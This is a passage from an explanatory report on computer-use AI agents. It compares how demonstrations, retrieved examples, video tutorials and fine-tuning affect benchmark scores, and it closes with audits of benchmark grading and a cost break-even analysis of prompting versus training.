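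Attempts also grew longer across the 33 office tasks, from an average of 173 steps to 216. The unguided agent here tended to stop too soon, whereas agents trained on short recordings often failed to detect that they had finished.

Consistency improved as well. UI-Mate attempted each of the 30 OSWorld tasks five times, and the published scores allow a count of how often the result varied:

| Result over five attempts | No demonstration | One demonstration |
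|---|---|---|
| Perfect score every time | 6 tasks | 14 tasks |
| Anything in between | 13 tasks | 10 tasks |
| Zero every time | 11 tasks | 6 tasks |

In Chrome, LibreOffice Impress and the VLC media player, the agent completed some tasks only sometimes on its own but every time with a demonstration. It evidently had the necessary skills and needed help to choose the right approach consistently. On four other tasks, a demonstration raised its score from zero in every attempt to perfect in every attempt, so the demonstration probably supplied something it didn't know.

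UI-Mate gives another reason to use demonstrations, which is that routine work depends on a person's own templates, file names and habits, and explaining them all in writing can take as long as doing the job. This argument is convincing for a monthly report that always follows the same steps. The tests support it only indirectly, because they score the final result and not whether the work was done in a particular person's way.

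### Does the agent need training in how to use demonstrations?

The GameDev tests included Kimi K2.6, a larger general-purpose model that hadn't had UI-Mate's demonstration training. With a demonstration, its average score rose from 83.5% to 88.5%, a gain of 5.0 points compared with UI-Mate's 4.4. The difference between those gains means little with only ten tasks, but Kimi's improvement shows that a model doesn't need special training to benefit from a demonstration.

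Kimi gained most on a mapping task in the program QGIS, where its score rose from 70% to 100% in all five attempts. Its score fell from 86% to 77% on a task about assembling a game scene.

*UI-Mate* gives Kimi's results only for GameDev, where online tutorials accompanied the human demonstrations. The demonstration training may still account for part of UI-Mate's larger gains on the office and OSWorld tasks. Testing this would require giving the same demonstrations to a version of UI-Mate without that training.

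### Demonstrations of related tasks

A user will more often have a recording of someone preparing last month's report than of someone preparing this month's. OSWorkerBench includes 45 human demonstrations of related tasks like this, where the workflow is similar but the names, values and starting files differ. UI-Mate's developers have tried only ten of them so far, and call the effect "net positive" but too unstable to report as a main result. The effect also depended on repeating part of the demonstration to match the number of items in the new task. In the email example, the demonstration was of the same task, so it already showed the repetition.

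There is firmer evidence from websites. Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptAgent*, gave GPT-4o one human demonstration of a different task. On Mind2Web, it came from the same website or, in a harder test, from the same broad category of websites. They also tested GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, which runs working copies of three kinds of website. These are the shares of whole tasks completed:

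| Test | No demonstration | Text only | Text and screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new websites | 15.8% | 19.6% | 22.5% |
| Mind2Web, new categories | 19.5% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

The gain was largest when the demonstration came from the same website, which suggests that the agent learned something about how that site works. Adding screenshots to a text-only demonstration raised the score by about two to three more points. Part of the Mind2Web gain could come from imitating the routes people usually take, because the benchmark gives no credit for reaching the goal another way. That explanation doesn't apply to VisualWebArena's live test, which checks the outcome, and the agent still gained 3.8 points there.

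"New" here means absent from Mind2Web's training data. GPT-4o's pretraining data may include text about many of these sites, so a demonstration could add more for a company's private software.

In a test on 30 tasks, going from one demonstration to ten added only 2.3 to 2.6 points. Extra demonstrations also did little for Gemini on AndroidControl.

Verma and colleagues also adapted an 18-billion-parameter model, CogAgent, but by changing its weights. They first used meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from a few examples:

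$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\sum_i \nabla L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

For each website $i$, the first update adjusts the weights $\theta$ to two demonstrations, giving $\theta_i$. The second changes the original weights according to how well $\theta_i$ does on two other tasks. The losses $L_i^{\text{train}}$ and $L_i^{\text{test}}$ measure the errors on the demonstrations and on the other tasks, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the updates. Fine-tuning the resulting model on two demonstrations from a new website gave a success rate of 17.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 3.4 times as many examples gave 12.4%, but that model received no demonstrations from the new site, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from meta-learning and how much from seeing the site.

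### Choosing which examples to show

If a company has hundreds of recordings, the agent's software has to pick one or two for the prompt. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, studied this choice with AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for things like email, shopping and payments. The agent controls the apps by writing code and doesn't have to find anything on a screen, so the results are relevant to planning but not to grounding.

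Their system first had GPT-4o attempt the practice tasks and kept the attempts that passed an automatic check. For each new task, it then searched these attempts for similar ones. AppWorld has three variants of every task, which makes it possible to test whether an agent can handle small changes:

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed | Completed in repeated runs | All three variants completed |
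|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% |
| One fixed example, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% |
| One attempt chosen at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| One attempt at a similar task | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% |
| Two attempts chosen together | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% |

Using two selected examples instead of the fixed one raised task completion by 15.2 points, success in repeated runs by 20.8 points, and success on all three variants by 23.2 points. As with UI-Mate, examples improved consistency more than an average success rate would show.

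Selection doesn't explain all of those gains, because the fixed example was also handwritten and used alone. The rows in between help separate the causes. Of the 20.8 points for repeated runs, 3.0 came from using one of the agent's own attempts, 13.6 from choosing a similar task, and 4.2 from adding a second example and choosing the pair together. For the three variants, the corresponding figures are 7.1, 7.1 and 9.0 points, but these are less certain because they rest on only 56 groups of tasks.

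Two selected examples also helped on harder tasks with apps that appeared in none of the examples, raising completion from 33.6% with the fixed example to 38.7%. Gupta and colleagues also list results for agents trained with eleven different methods. Only one of these methods beat GPT-4o with selected examples on tasks with familiar apps, and three did on the harder tasks. The trained agents used a different model with 32 billion parameters, so this isn't a direct comparison of prompting and training.

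### The same kind of video as an example and as training data

YouTube has tutorials for most popular programs, but a video doesn't record which keys and buttons the person pressed. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to infer the action from the screens before and after it. After training on about 600,000 automatically recorded actions on web pages, the model identified 91.7% of test actions correctly, including details such as the position of a click.

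This let them turn videos into trajectories and use these in two ways. For prompting, their system searched for tutorials on each task and kept up to three. For training, they used 53,125 videos about 69 applications. The results on OSWorld are:

| Agent | Use of the videos | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt | 19.0% | 22.0% | 3.0 points |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompt | 21.8% | 24.3% | 2.5 points |
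| Jedi, with o3 as planner | Prompt | 50.6% | 52.8% | 2.2 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompt | 43.9% | 45.5% | 1.6 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Training | 27.3% | 31.1% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Training | 1.9% | 13.0% | 11.1 points |

Training produced the larger gains, but on different models. The model that gained 11.1 points could barely do any of the tasks beforehand. UI-TARS, which had already learned to use computers, gained 3.8 points, only slightly more than the best gain from prompting. Thousands of videos may add much less to a trained agent than to an untrained one. Each gain from prompting amounts to only about 6 to 11 tasks, so it is uncertain on its own, though all four agents improved.

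Screenshots from the videos, without the actions, didn't help any of the three general models. Adding the actions helped, and adding reasons for them, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, contributed at least half of the final gain. Trajectories from randomly chosen videos didn't change o3's score, so o3 was benefiting from relevant content and not just from seeing how an agent should act.

Song and colleagues also tried a less accurate way of labelling the actions, which was right 72.3% of the time. In prompts, these labels lowered the scores of o3 and Claude by less than a point. As training data, they lowered UI-TARS's score by 3.5 points on OSWorld and 5.2 on a set of Windows tasks, though Qwen still improved. Bad examples can do more harm in training because training on many of them changes how a model acts on every task, whereas a model can ignore a bad example in its prompt.

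Even a relevant tutorial may contain only a few useful seconds. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut videos into short segments and described what each one achieves. For a task about filling blank spreadsheet cells, one segment shows how to use "Find All". Before each action, the agent keeps its current segment if it still applies, and otherwise picks the most helpful one or none. This raised Jedi's score on OSWorld by 2.1 points and another agent's score on WebArena, a set of website tasks, by 4.2 points. It also worked better than written tutorials or the videos' transcripts.

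### Examples after fine-tuning

If an agent has already learned from many demonstrations, examples in the prompt may repeat what it knows. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, tested this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. Their software explores phone apps, maps which actions lead from one screen to another, and plans long routes through the map. They fine-tuned the model on 3,237 of the resulting trajectories and tested it on apps that weren't in the training data, with and without retrieved examples:

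| Measure | Fine-tuned? | No examples | With examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | No | 62.6% | 64.4% | 1.8 points |
| Correct steps | Yes | 77.3% | 78.0% | 0.7 points |
| Correct element on the screen | No | 60.8% | 63.3% | 2.5 points |
| Correct element on the screen | Yes | 69.9% | 71.9% | 1.9 points |

Fine-tuning alone added 14.7 points to the share of correct steps, far more than the examples did. After fine-tuning, examples raised that share by less than half as much as before, a gain small enough to be due to chance. They kept most of their benefit for finding the right element, perhaps because the layout of an unfamiliar app is harder to learn in advance.

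These are scores for single steps by one small model, so they don't rule out a larger effect on whole tasks. UI-Mate had much more training and still gained 18 points in complete success from a demonstration, but that demonstration showed the exact task. Training on other apps can teach general skill, but not task details such as how many customers to follow up or which copy of a game character to change.

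### When a demonstration does harm

UI-Mate scored lower with a demonstration than without one on 4 of the 30 OSWorld tasks. On one of them, which involved several applications, its score fell from perfect in all five attempts to zero in all five, which is too consistent to be chance. The developers suggest that the agent misapplied the demonstrated procedure or that the procedure conflicted with what was on the screen.

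With a demonstration in the prompt, scores rose on 28 office tasks and fell on 4, including the only task the agent had completed in every attempt without one. On a task in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, the score fell from 40% to zero, and the average attempt shrank from 85 steps to 31. The recorded demonstration has only 16 steps, so the agent may have followed it to the end and stopped without checking the result, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

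An outdated recording can cause the same kind of conflict. If a new version of a program has moved a setting to another menu, an agent that follows the old route may change the wrong setting or search for a button that no longer exists. A tutorial for the wrong operating system can cause similar problems, and Liu and colleagues' video system tries to filter out such tutorials before the agent sees them.

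A demonstration may also lead an agent away from a shorter method it would otherwise use. Without demonstrations, Kimi often used typed commands to skip long sequences of clicks. The GameDev demonstrations mostly showed people clicking through menus, and with them Kimi's average attempt grew from 226 steps to 258. Its scores still improved, because the longer route made it more likely to get the details right.

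## Do today's strongest agents owe their scores to prompting or to training?

The available evidence suggests that today's strongest agents owe their scores mostly to training. The leading models of 2026 complete more than 80% of OSWorld-Verified tasks from an instruction alone, but their makers had already trained them to use computers. When UI-Mate's developers gave an existing model further training of this kind, its rate of complete success on long office tasks rose from about 23% to 41%. Outside researchers cannot make the same comparison for the strongest models because their makers do not release the training data or intermediate versions.

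### Where the scores stand

R&D World (2026) listed these results on OSWorld-Verified in June 2026:

| Model | Maker | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 85.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 78.7% |

All of these scores are far above the 23.0% that Feizi and colleagues reported in 2025 for OpenAI's o3 working alone. The Anthropic models now score within two points of each other, or about seven tasks, so this benchmark no longer separates them well.

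Agents have more room to improve on OSWorld 2.0. One task requires the agent to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading amounts from untidy receipts and tracing an order through email and a bank account. A new email changes the task while the agent is working. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%.

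Much higher numbers soon followed, but many of them measure something else. Epoch AI charts binary accuracy, which counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, the average share of checkpoints that they pass. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% in the same tests in which it completed 20.6% of tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, it therefore still earned

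$$\frac{54.8-20.6}{100-20.6} \approx 43\%$$

of the credit on average. A partial score above 50% can go with an agent that leaves four jobs out of five unfinished.

The versions of the test differ too. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, the scores come from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and modified grading. Tabbit lists Anthropic's own partial scores, and AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) gives the share of tasks that Fable 5.1 completed:

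| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original, June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset | 65.7% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset | 70.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset | 72.6% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's figures | 75.4% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's figures | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Opus 5's two scores are 5.2 points apart. If the same difference applied to Fable 5.1, it would score 72.7% on the offline subset, level with GPT-6 Astra. This estimate is rough, but the five-point lead in the published figures isn't good evidence that Fable 5.1 is better than GPT-6 Astra at using a computer. The rise in completed tasks from 20.6% to 41.7% is large enough that some of it is probably real, although changes to the test may account for part of it.

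*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can run typed commands as well as click, while most of the official results come from agents that only use the screen. The paper also used one model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator.

The newest models appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had reached 59.3%. Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

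### How far can the scoring programs be trusted?

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every attempt from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then judged all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed, plus 30 on which they agreed. The final verdict was that 15.3% of the failures were wrong, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%:

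| Benchmark | Failures checked | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant encountered a broken search engine and then an anti-bot test. The audit found no errors in WorkArena's checks, which read the records in the business software directly.

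For Opus 4.8, the correction would be small. It failed 16.6% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, and if 14.0% of those failures were really successes, its score would rise by 2.3 points to about 86%. The true correction could be larger, because a strong agent has fewer real failures, so scoring errors may make up a larger share of its recorded failures.

The audit looked only at failures, so it couldn't find undeserved successes, but other audits did. *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately wrong and correct answers through the official checks of several benchmarks and found that the checks sometimes rejected correct answers but more often accepted wrong ones. On Agents' Last Exam, the checks for 27 of the 82 tasks examined made at least one of these errors. One check on a gene-analysis task didn't penalize the inclusion of genes that didn't belong in the answer. With defects in a third of the tasks examined,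 a lead of about five points on that test is weak evidence that one model is better.

On OSWorld, *VeriCUA* found errors in the opposite direction. Its judge passed 28 attempts that the official check had failed, and about 18 of those were real successes. Overall, these errors are a reason to ignore small gaps between models, but they can't explain a rise from 23% to over 80%.

### What "prompted" means now

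RCI and the leading agents of 2026 both count as prompted, because users don't change the model's weights. But the newer agents' developers trained them for computer use, while OpenAI hadn't trained RCI's models specifically to click through web pages. Users usually give the newer agents no demonstrations.

Current models have already learned in training much of what RCI had to show through examples in the prompt, so a zero-shot score now partly reflects that training.

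The makers say little about this training. OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't say which programs the model practiced on or how much. The Decoder reports hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, which gives some idea of the scale.

Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had trained Claude on a few simple programs and that the skill had carried over to others. This suggests that a small amount of training can have broad effects, which is plausible for a model already pretrained on text about menus, files and spreadsheets. But the statement is two years old and concerns a much weaker agent, so we can't infer from it how Anthropic trained Fable 5.1.

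### The same model before and after training

Developers who publish their models' weights disclose much more. The developers of UI-Mate, at Tencent, started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They compared the two on all 100 tasks in OSWorkerBench, of which the demonstration tests had used 33. Neither model received a demonstration here:

| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Mate-27B | Gain |
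|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 23.3% | 41.0% | 17.7 points |
| Score with partial credit | 52.4% | 76.9% | 24.5 points |

The developers made their training tasks from existing collections of everyday computer tasks, steps on which agents had failed, real documents and websites, and lists of what each program can do. Agents attempted the tasks, and the developers filtered the attempts. Without further guidance, this process produces mostly short tasks in a single program, because those are easiest to set up. *UI-Mate* therefore sorts the data into a tree of skills to find gaps, and later rounds of collection focus on filling them. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the filtered attempts, followed by reinforcement learning.

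This is the best available measure of what computer-use training adds, since both agents have the same underlying network. However, the 17.7 points are only the gain from the extra training, because Qwen3.6-27B completed 23% of these long tasks before it, and general Qwen models could already operate a screen. The gain may also look larger than it would elsewhere, because the developers weighted their training data towards office work and then tested UI-Mate on their own office benchmark.

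UI-Mate's results on benchmarks built by others ease the second worry. It scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, less than two points behind GPT-5.5, and 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks. Specialised training therefore brought a fairly small model close to a leading general one on short desktop tasks.

### Learning from a prompted teacher

Training and prompting are also harder to separate because prompted agents now produce much of the training data. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe a family of web agents with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that learned entirely by supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working from a prompt, was the teacher:

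1. A language model invents tasks for a website, varying their difficulty, wording and the kind of user who might ask.
2. GPT-5.4 attempts each task. Another model plays the user and supplies missing details when asked.
3. Three automatic checks examine the attempt. The first asks whether the result is correct, the second whether the route was efficient, and the third whether the agent asked permission before an irreversible step such as a purchase.
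4. An attempt that passes all three becomes a training example.

The researchers stopped GPT-5.4 from using some of its abilities. It could have skipped many clicks by writing a complicated URL that led straight to the search results, but a small model would have trouble copying that and would learn nothing about the page from the recording.

Agents shouldn't practise sending email or booking flights on live websites, so the team also built six imitation websites with their own databases. A coding agent wrote each one from recordings of people using similar sites, and people then reviewed it, typically over three to five rounds. Human demonstrations were therefore still used, but to show the coding agent what to build rather than to provide actions to imitate.

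These are the results on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites:

| Agent | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B, the previous generation | Fine-tuning | 34.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Training by another team | 48.6% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | Fine-tuning | 63.4% |
| Fara-1.5-27B | Fine-tuning | 72.3% |
| Earlier system of several cooperating agents | Prompting | 67% |
| Single GPT-5.4 agent, the teacher | Prompting | 83% |

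The prompted teacher, GPT-5.4, is still the best agent here, about 11 points ahead of its largest student. But it is also a much more capable model, and OpenAI hasn't described its training in detail, so its lead doesn't show that prompting works better than training. Unlike UI-Mate's results, these don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because they don't include the Qwen3.5 models that the Fara-1.5 agents started from. The 29-point improvement over Fara-7B reflects the combined effect of a newer starting model, a better teacher and better data.

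The two prompted systems show that the prompt now plays a smaller role. The earlier one divided the work between a coordinating agent and several helpers. Awadallah and colleagues replaced it with one GPT-5.4 agent that calls its tools in a loop, and success rose by 16 points. A model that reliably writes its actions in the right format depends less on an elaborate prompt such as RCI's.

### Training doesn't cover every interface

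If computer-use training taught a fully general skill, agents would do about as well in an unusual program as in a familiar one. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 113 tasks in six environments. Some tasks use LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, as in OSWorld, but combine more operations. Others use Tableau, a charting program that the researchers believe is rare in agents' training data, or MiniWord, a text editor they designed with unfamiliar icons and an unusual layout.

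Agents that came close to human performance on simple tasks completed at most about 10% of the long ones. They also did poorly in unfamiliar programs and on precise actions such as tracing the outline of an object. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to training, which they say mostly uses demonstrations from around 100 environments and leaves agents without detailed knowledge of any particular program. Their tests date from March 2026, before Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are probably out of date.

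The proposed remedy supports the explanation. Before receiving any tasks, the agent explores a program by working through its buttons and menus:

- It picks an unexplored option, restarts the program and repeats the actions that lead there.
- It tries the option, and a second module judges the result.
- If the actions complete a useful function, the agent saves them as a skill. If they open further options, it adds those to the list. If they fail, it tries again a limited number of times and then records the failure.

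The agent later combines these skills into longer procedures. Success on long tasks rose from about 10% to about 30%, which suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from not knowing the program. The method combines training and prompting. A small fine-tuned model writes the plan, and when the plan fails, the relevant skills go into the general agent's prompt. The researchers also supplied ready-made techniques for precise actions, so exploration doesn't account for the whole gain.

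*Learn from Move* tests a different weakness, with tasks so short that memory and planning hardly matter. In one of them, the agent has to drag a shape into its outline, but the shape doesn't move by the same distance as the mouse. If the agent moves the mouse by $\Delta u$, the shape moves by

$$\Delta p = g\,\Delta u$$

and the value of $g$ changes from one attempt to the next. No amount of knowledge about software reveals it in advance. The agent has to move the mouse by, say, 20 pixels, see the shape move by 50, work out that $g$ is 2.5 and then move another 40 pixels to cover a remaining distance of 100.

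Frontier models had particular trouble with tasks of this type. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on examples of trying, observing and correcting, and it succeeded in 50.0% of 900 attempts over six kinds of task. That was comparable to several frontier models. The form of the training mattered a great deal:

| Training for the 9-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
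| Separate mouse movements, several per phase | 50.0% |
| Separate mouse movements, one per phase | 27.6% |
| Ordinary click and drag actions | 19.6% |

In an ordinary drag, the agent can't see that the shape has gone too far until the drag is over. When the drag is split into separate movements, the agent gets a new screenshot after each one. Reinforcement learning then raised success on the dragging task from 41.3% to 92.0%.

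A small specialist can therefore match much larger general models on a skill that their training seems to have neglected. But the specialist had practised the kinds of task used in the test, and its skill was narrow. After similar practice at rotating part of an image by an unknown ratio, it succeeded in only 27.3% of attempts in one version and 11.3% in the other. Applying the same step-by-step movements to the ordinary task of finding things on a screen improved accuracy by less than one point over conventional reinforcement learning.

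### What is left for agents to learn

The strongest agents now fail in different ways than earlier ones did. Of the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues confirmed as genuine, more came from bad plans and missed feedback than from clicks in the wrong place. For example, an agent might repeat an action that had no effect or stop without checking the result. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* similarly handled single actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

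Grounding has improved quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small elements in professional software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%. This fits the view that training has taught agents to operate a screen but has done less to help them keep track of long tasks.

### What secret training data hide

GPT-6 Astra also scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI credits the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from practice with computers rather than from a generally better model. To separate the two, someone would have to test a version of GPT-6 Astra without the computer-use training, using the same prompt.

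The numbers of demonstrations and practice attempts used to train GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are secret, so a ratio like the one between CC-Net's demonstrations and RCI's can't be calculated for them either. An agent that edits a LibreOffice document without an example in its prompt may have practised in LibreOffice many thousands of times or hardly at all, and its score doesn't show which.

As with MiniWoB++, it's unclear how new the test tasks are to the models, because OSWorld has been public since 2024. Dong and colleagues add that an agent with web access can find answers during the test. Because GPT-6 Astra might have encountered old software flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of a hacking test from flaws less than about three months old. The model scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the gap doesn't measure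 the effect of earlier exposure.

A similar test for computer use would need new tasks of the same length and difficulty as the old ones. OSWorld 2.0's tasks are far longer, which alone could explain why Opus 4.8's score fell from over 83% to 20.6%. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had seen the old tasks.

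## What does each approach cost, and when does training pay for itself?

Training costs money upfront, while prompting costs money on every run, so which is cheaper depends mainly on how often the task comes up. At late-2026 prices, replacing a mid-priced general model with a specialist that costs $20,000 to build pays off after about 50,000 runs. A busy online service could reach that number in ten days, while a weekly report would take centuries. If the cheapest general models do the task well enough, they could eliminate the saving.

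### What training costs before the first run

Humphreys and colleagues paid CC-Net's participants by the hour but don't give the rate. At an assumed $15 an hour, the 6,300 hours of recordings would have cost about $95,000, or four cents for each 9.5-second demonstration. At the same wage, each three-minute recording for PC Agent-E would have cost 75 cents.

Labour costs include training the annotators as well as paying them for recording time. *On the Effects of Data Scale on Computer Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the AndroidControl paper, reports that the dataset's 20 annotators each needed several weeks of training on top of their year of recording.

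Developers can use a prompted model to produce the demonstrations instead. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent on 145,603 runs by prompted agents. They estimate that producing and checking one run costs $0.59 with OpenAI's o4-mini, $1.00 with GPT-5 and $1.08 with o3. Checking accounts for only two to five cents of that. At these rates, the whole dataset would cost between $86,000 and $157,000.

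A generated run is therefore not much cheaper than 75 cents of a person's time. Its main advantage is speed. Forty machines could complete about 600 runs an hour, the same number as 30 people who each take three minutes per recording.

The estimate may be too high, because it comes from runs that averaged about 19 steps, while those in the final dataset averaged 6.9. It may also be too low, because it appears to cover one complete attempt and not the failures along the way. On tasks from the main collection of websites, 43% of attempts passed the checks, compared with 3% of attempts to find flights. If every attempt cost $1, whether or not it succeeded, a usable run would cost about $2.30 on the main websites and $33 for flight searches. The true figures are probably lower, since many failed attempts ended early.

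Computation can cost less than the data. Awadallah and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model of the later Fara-1.5 agents on 32 Nvidia B200 processors for about four days, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 64 for about five. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, the training runs would cost roughly $15,000 and $38,000.

The developer may have to pay some of this cost again when the software changes or the agent needs to work in new programs. Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, succeeded on 18.8% of tasks in six imitation apps, such as an email program and a calendar. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5, which had trained in those apps, reached 71.8%, though it also had a newer starting model and better data. Smaller differences between the training software and the real software do less harm. In a separate experiment, training on imitations of four websites raised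 success on the real sites from 73.4% to 83.4%, even though the layouts didn't match exactly.

Fine-tuning a rented model has to pay for itself before the provider withdraws the model. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company has closed fine-tuning to new users and will keep existing fine-tuned models available only until it retires their base models.

### What prompting costs on every run

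RCI calls the language model several times per action, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it more expensive than methods that call the model only once. RCI uses three calls for the plan and two to five for each action, so forwarding an email in four actions takes 11 to 23 calls, compared with four for an agent that makes one call per action.

Newer agents mostly do make one call per action, but every call sends the instructions and much of the history again. Awadallah and colleagues compared a prompted GPT-5 agent with Fara-7B on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites:

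| Average per task | GPT-5, prompted | Fara-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Tokens read | 147,000 | 124,000 |
| Tokens written | 13,000 | 1,100 |
| Cost | $0.316 | $0.025 |
| Success rate | 91.1% | 73.5% |

Nearly all of the difference in cost comes from the larger model's higher price per token. At Fara-7B's rate of about $0.20 per million tokens, the GPT-5 agent would have cost about three cents per task. Its longer answers also take more time, because a model generates one token at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

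Examples make every call longer. In the AppWorld tests of Gupta and colleagues, each example trajectory added about 100,000 tokens to a run because the agent's software sends the trajectory with every call. Over 13 calls, that is about 7,700 tokens per call. Going from one example to two raised the average cost per task by 40%. But examples can offset part of their cost by helping the agent finish in fewer steps. With two well-chosen examples, the average run fell from 21.9 steps to 11.5.

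Even when a prompt contains no examples, the definitions of Anthropic's computer-use tools add about 4,500 tokens to each request, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Over a run of 17 requests, that adds up to about 75,000 tokens.

### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of training, $c_p$ the cost of one run with the prompted agent and $c_t$ the cost of one run with the trained agent. Training pays for itself once the number of runs exceeds

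$$N^* = \frac{F}{c_p - c_t}$$

Suppose a company wants a specialist model for one web task. Fara-7B's training data contained fewer than 4,000 flight tasks and fewer than 4,000 hotel tasks, so we assume the company needs 4,000 successful runs. If each run costs $2, and engineering, computation and testing cost $12,000, then $F$ = $20,000. A difficult task could cost far more.

For the cost per run, take the GPT-5 agent's token counts at the current price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. Then

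$$c_p = 0.147 \times \$2 + 0.013 \times \$10 \approx \$0.42$$

With Fara-7B's $0.025 as $c_t$, each run saves about $0.40, and $N^*$ is about 50,000.

Training pays for itself after 50,000 runs. A weekly report would take about 960 years to reach that number, and cheaper training wouldn't change the decision, because the prompted agent costs only about $22 a year. If a task comes up 5,000 times a day, prompting costs about $2,100 a day and the trained agent about $125, so training pays for itself in ten days. At 50 runs a day, it takes nearly three years, and the software may well have changed by then.

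This calculation assumes that both agents succeed equally often. If they don't, the cost of failures belongs in the formula:

$$N^* = \frac{F}{(c_p - c_t) - L\,(s_p - s_t)}$$

Here $s_p$ and $s_t$ are the success rates of the prompted and trained agents, and $L$ is the cost of fixing a failed run. On WebVoyager, the GPT-5 agent's success rate was 17.6 points higher than Fara-7B's. At that gap, if fixing a failure costs more than about $2.27, which is less than five minutes of work at $30 an hour, the 40-cent saving disappears and training never pays for itself, however many runs there are. The gap might be smaller or absent for an agent trained for only one task, so a company should measure both success rates before relying on the difference in token prices.

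### How caching, snippets and falling prices change the answer

With prompt caching, the provider stores a part of the prompt that it has already processed and charges less when later requests begin the same way. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and a twentieth of the normal price each time a request reuses it. The table below assumes that 80% of an ordinary run's input comes from the cache, and that at 5,000 runs a day a shared example is almost always there:

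| Prompted agent | Cost per run | Runs to recover $20,000 | Time at 5,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $1.70 | 12,000 | 2 days |
| Sonnet 5.5 with one example trajectory, no caching | $0.62 | 33,000 | 7 days |
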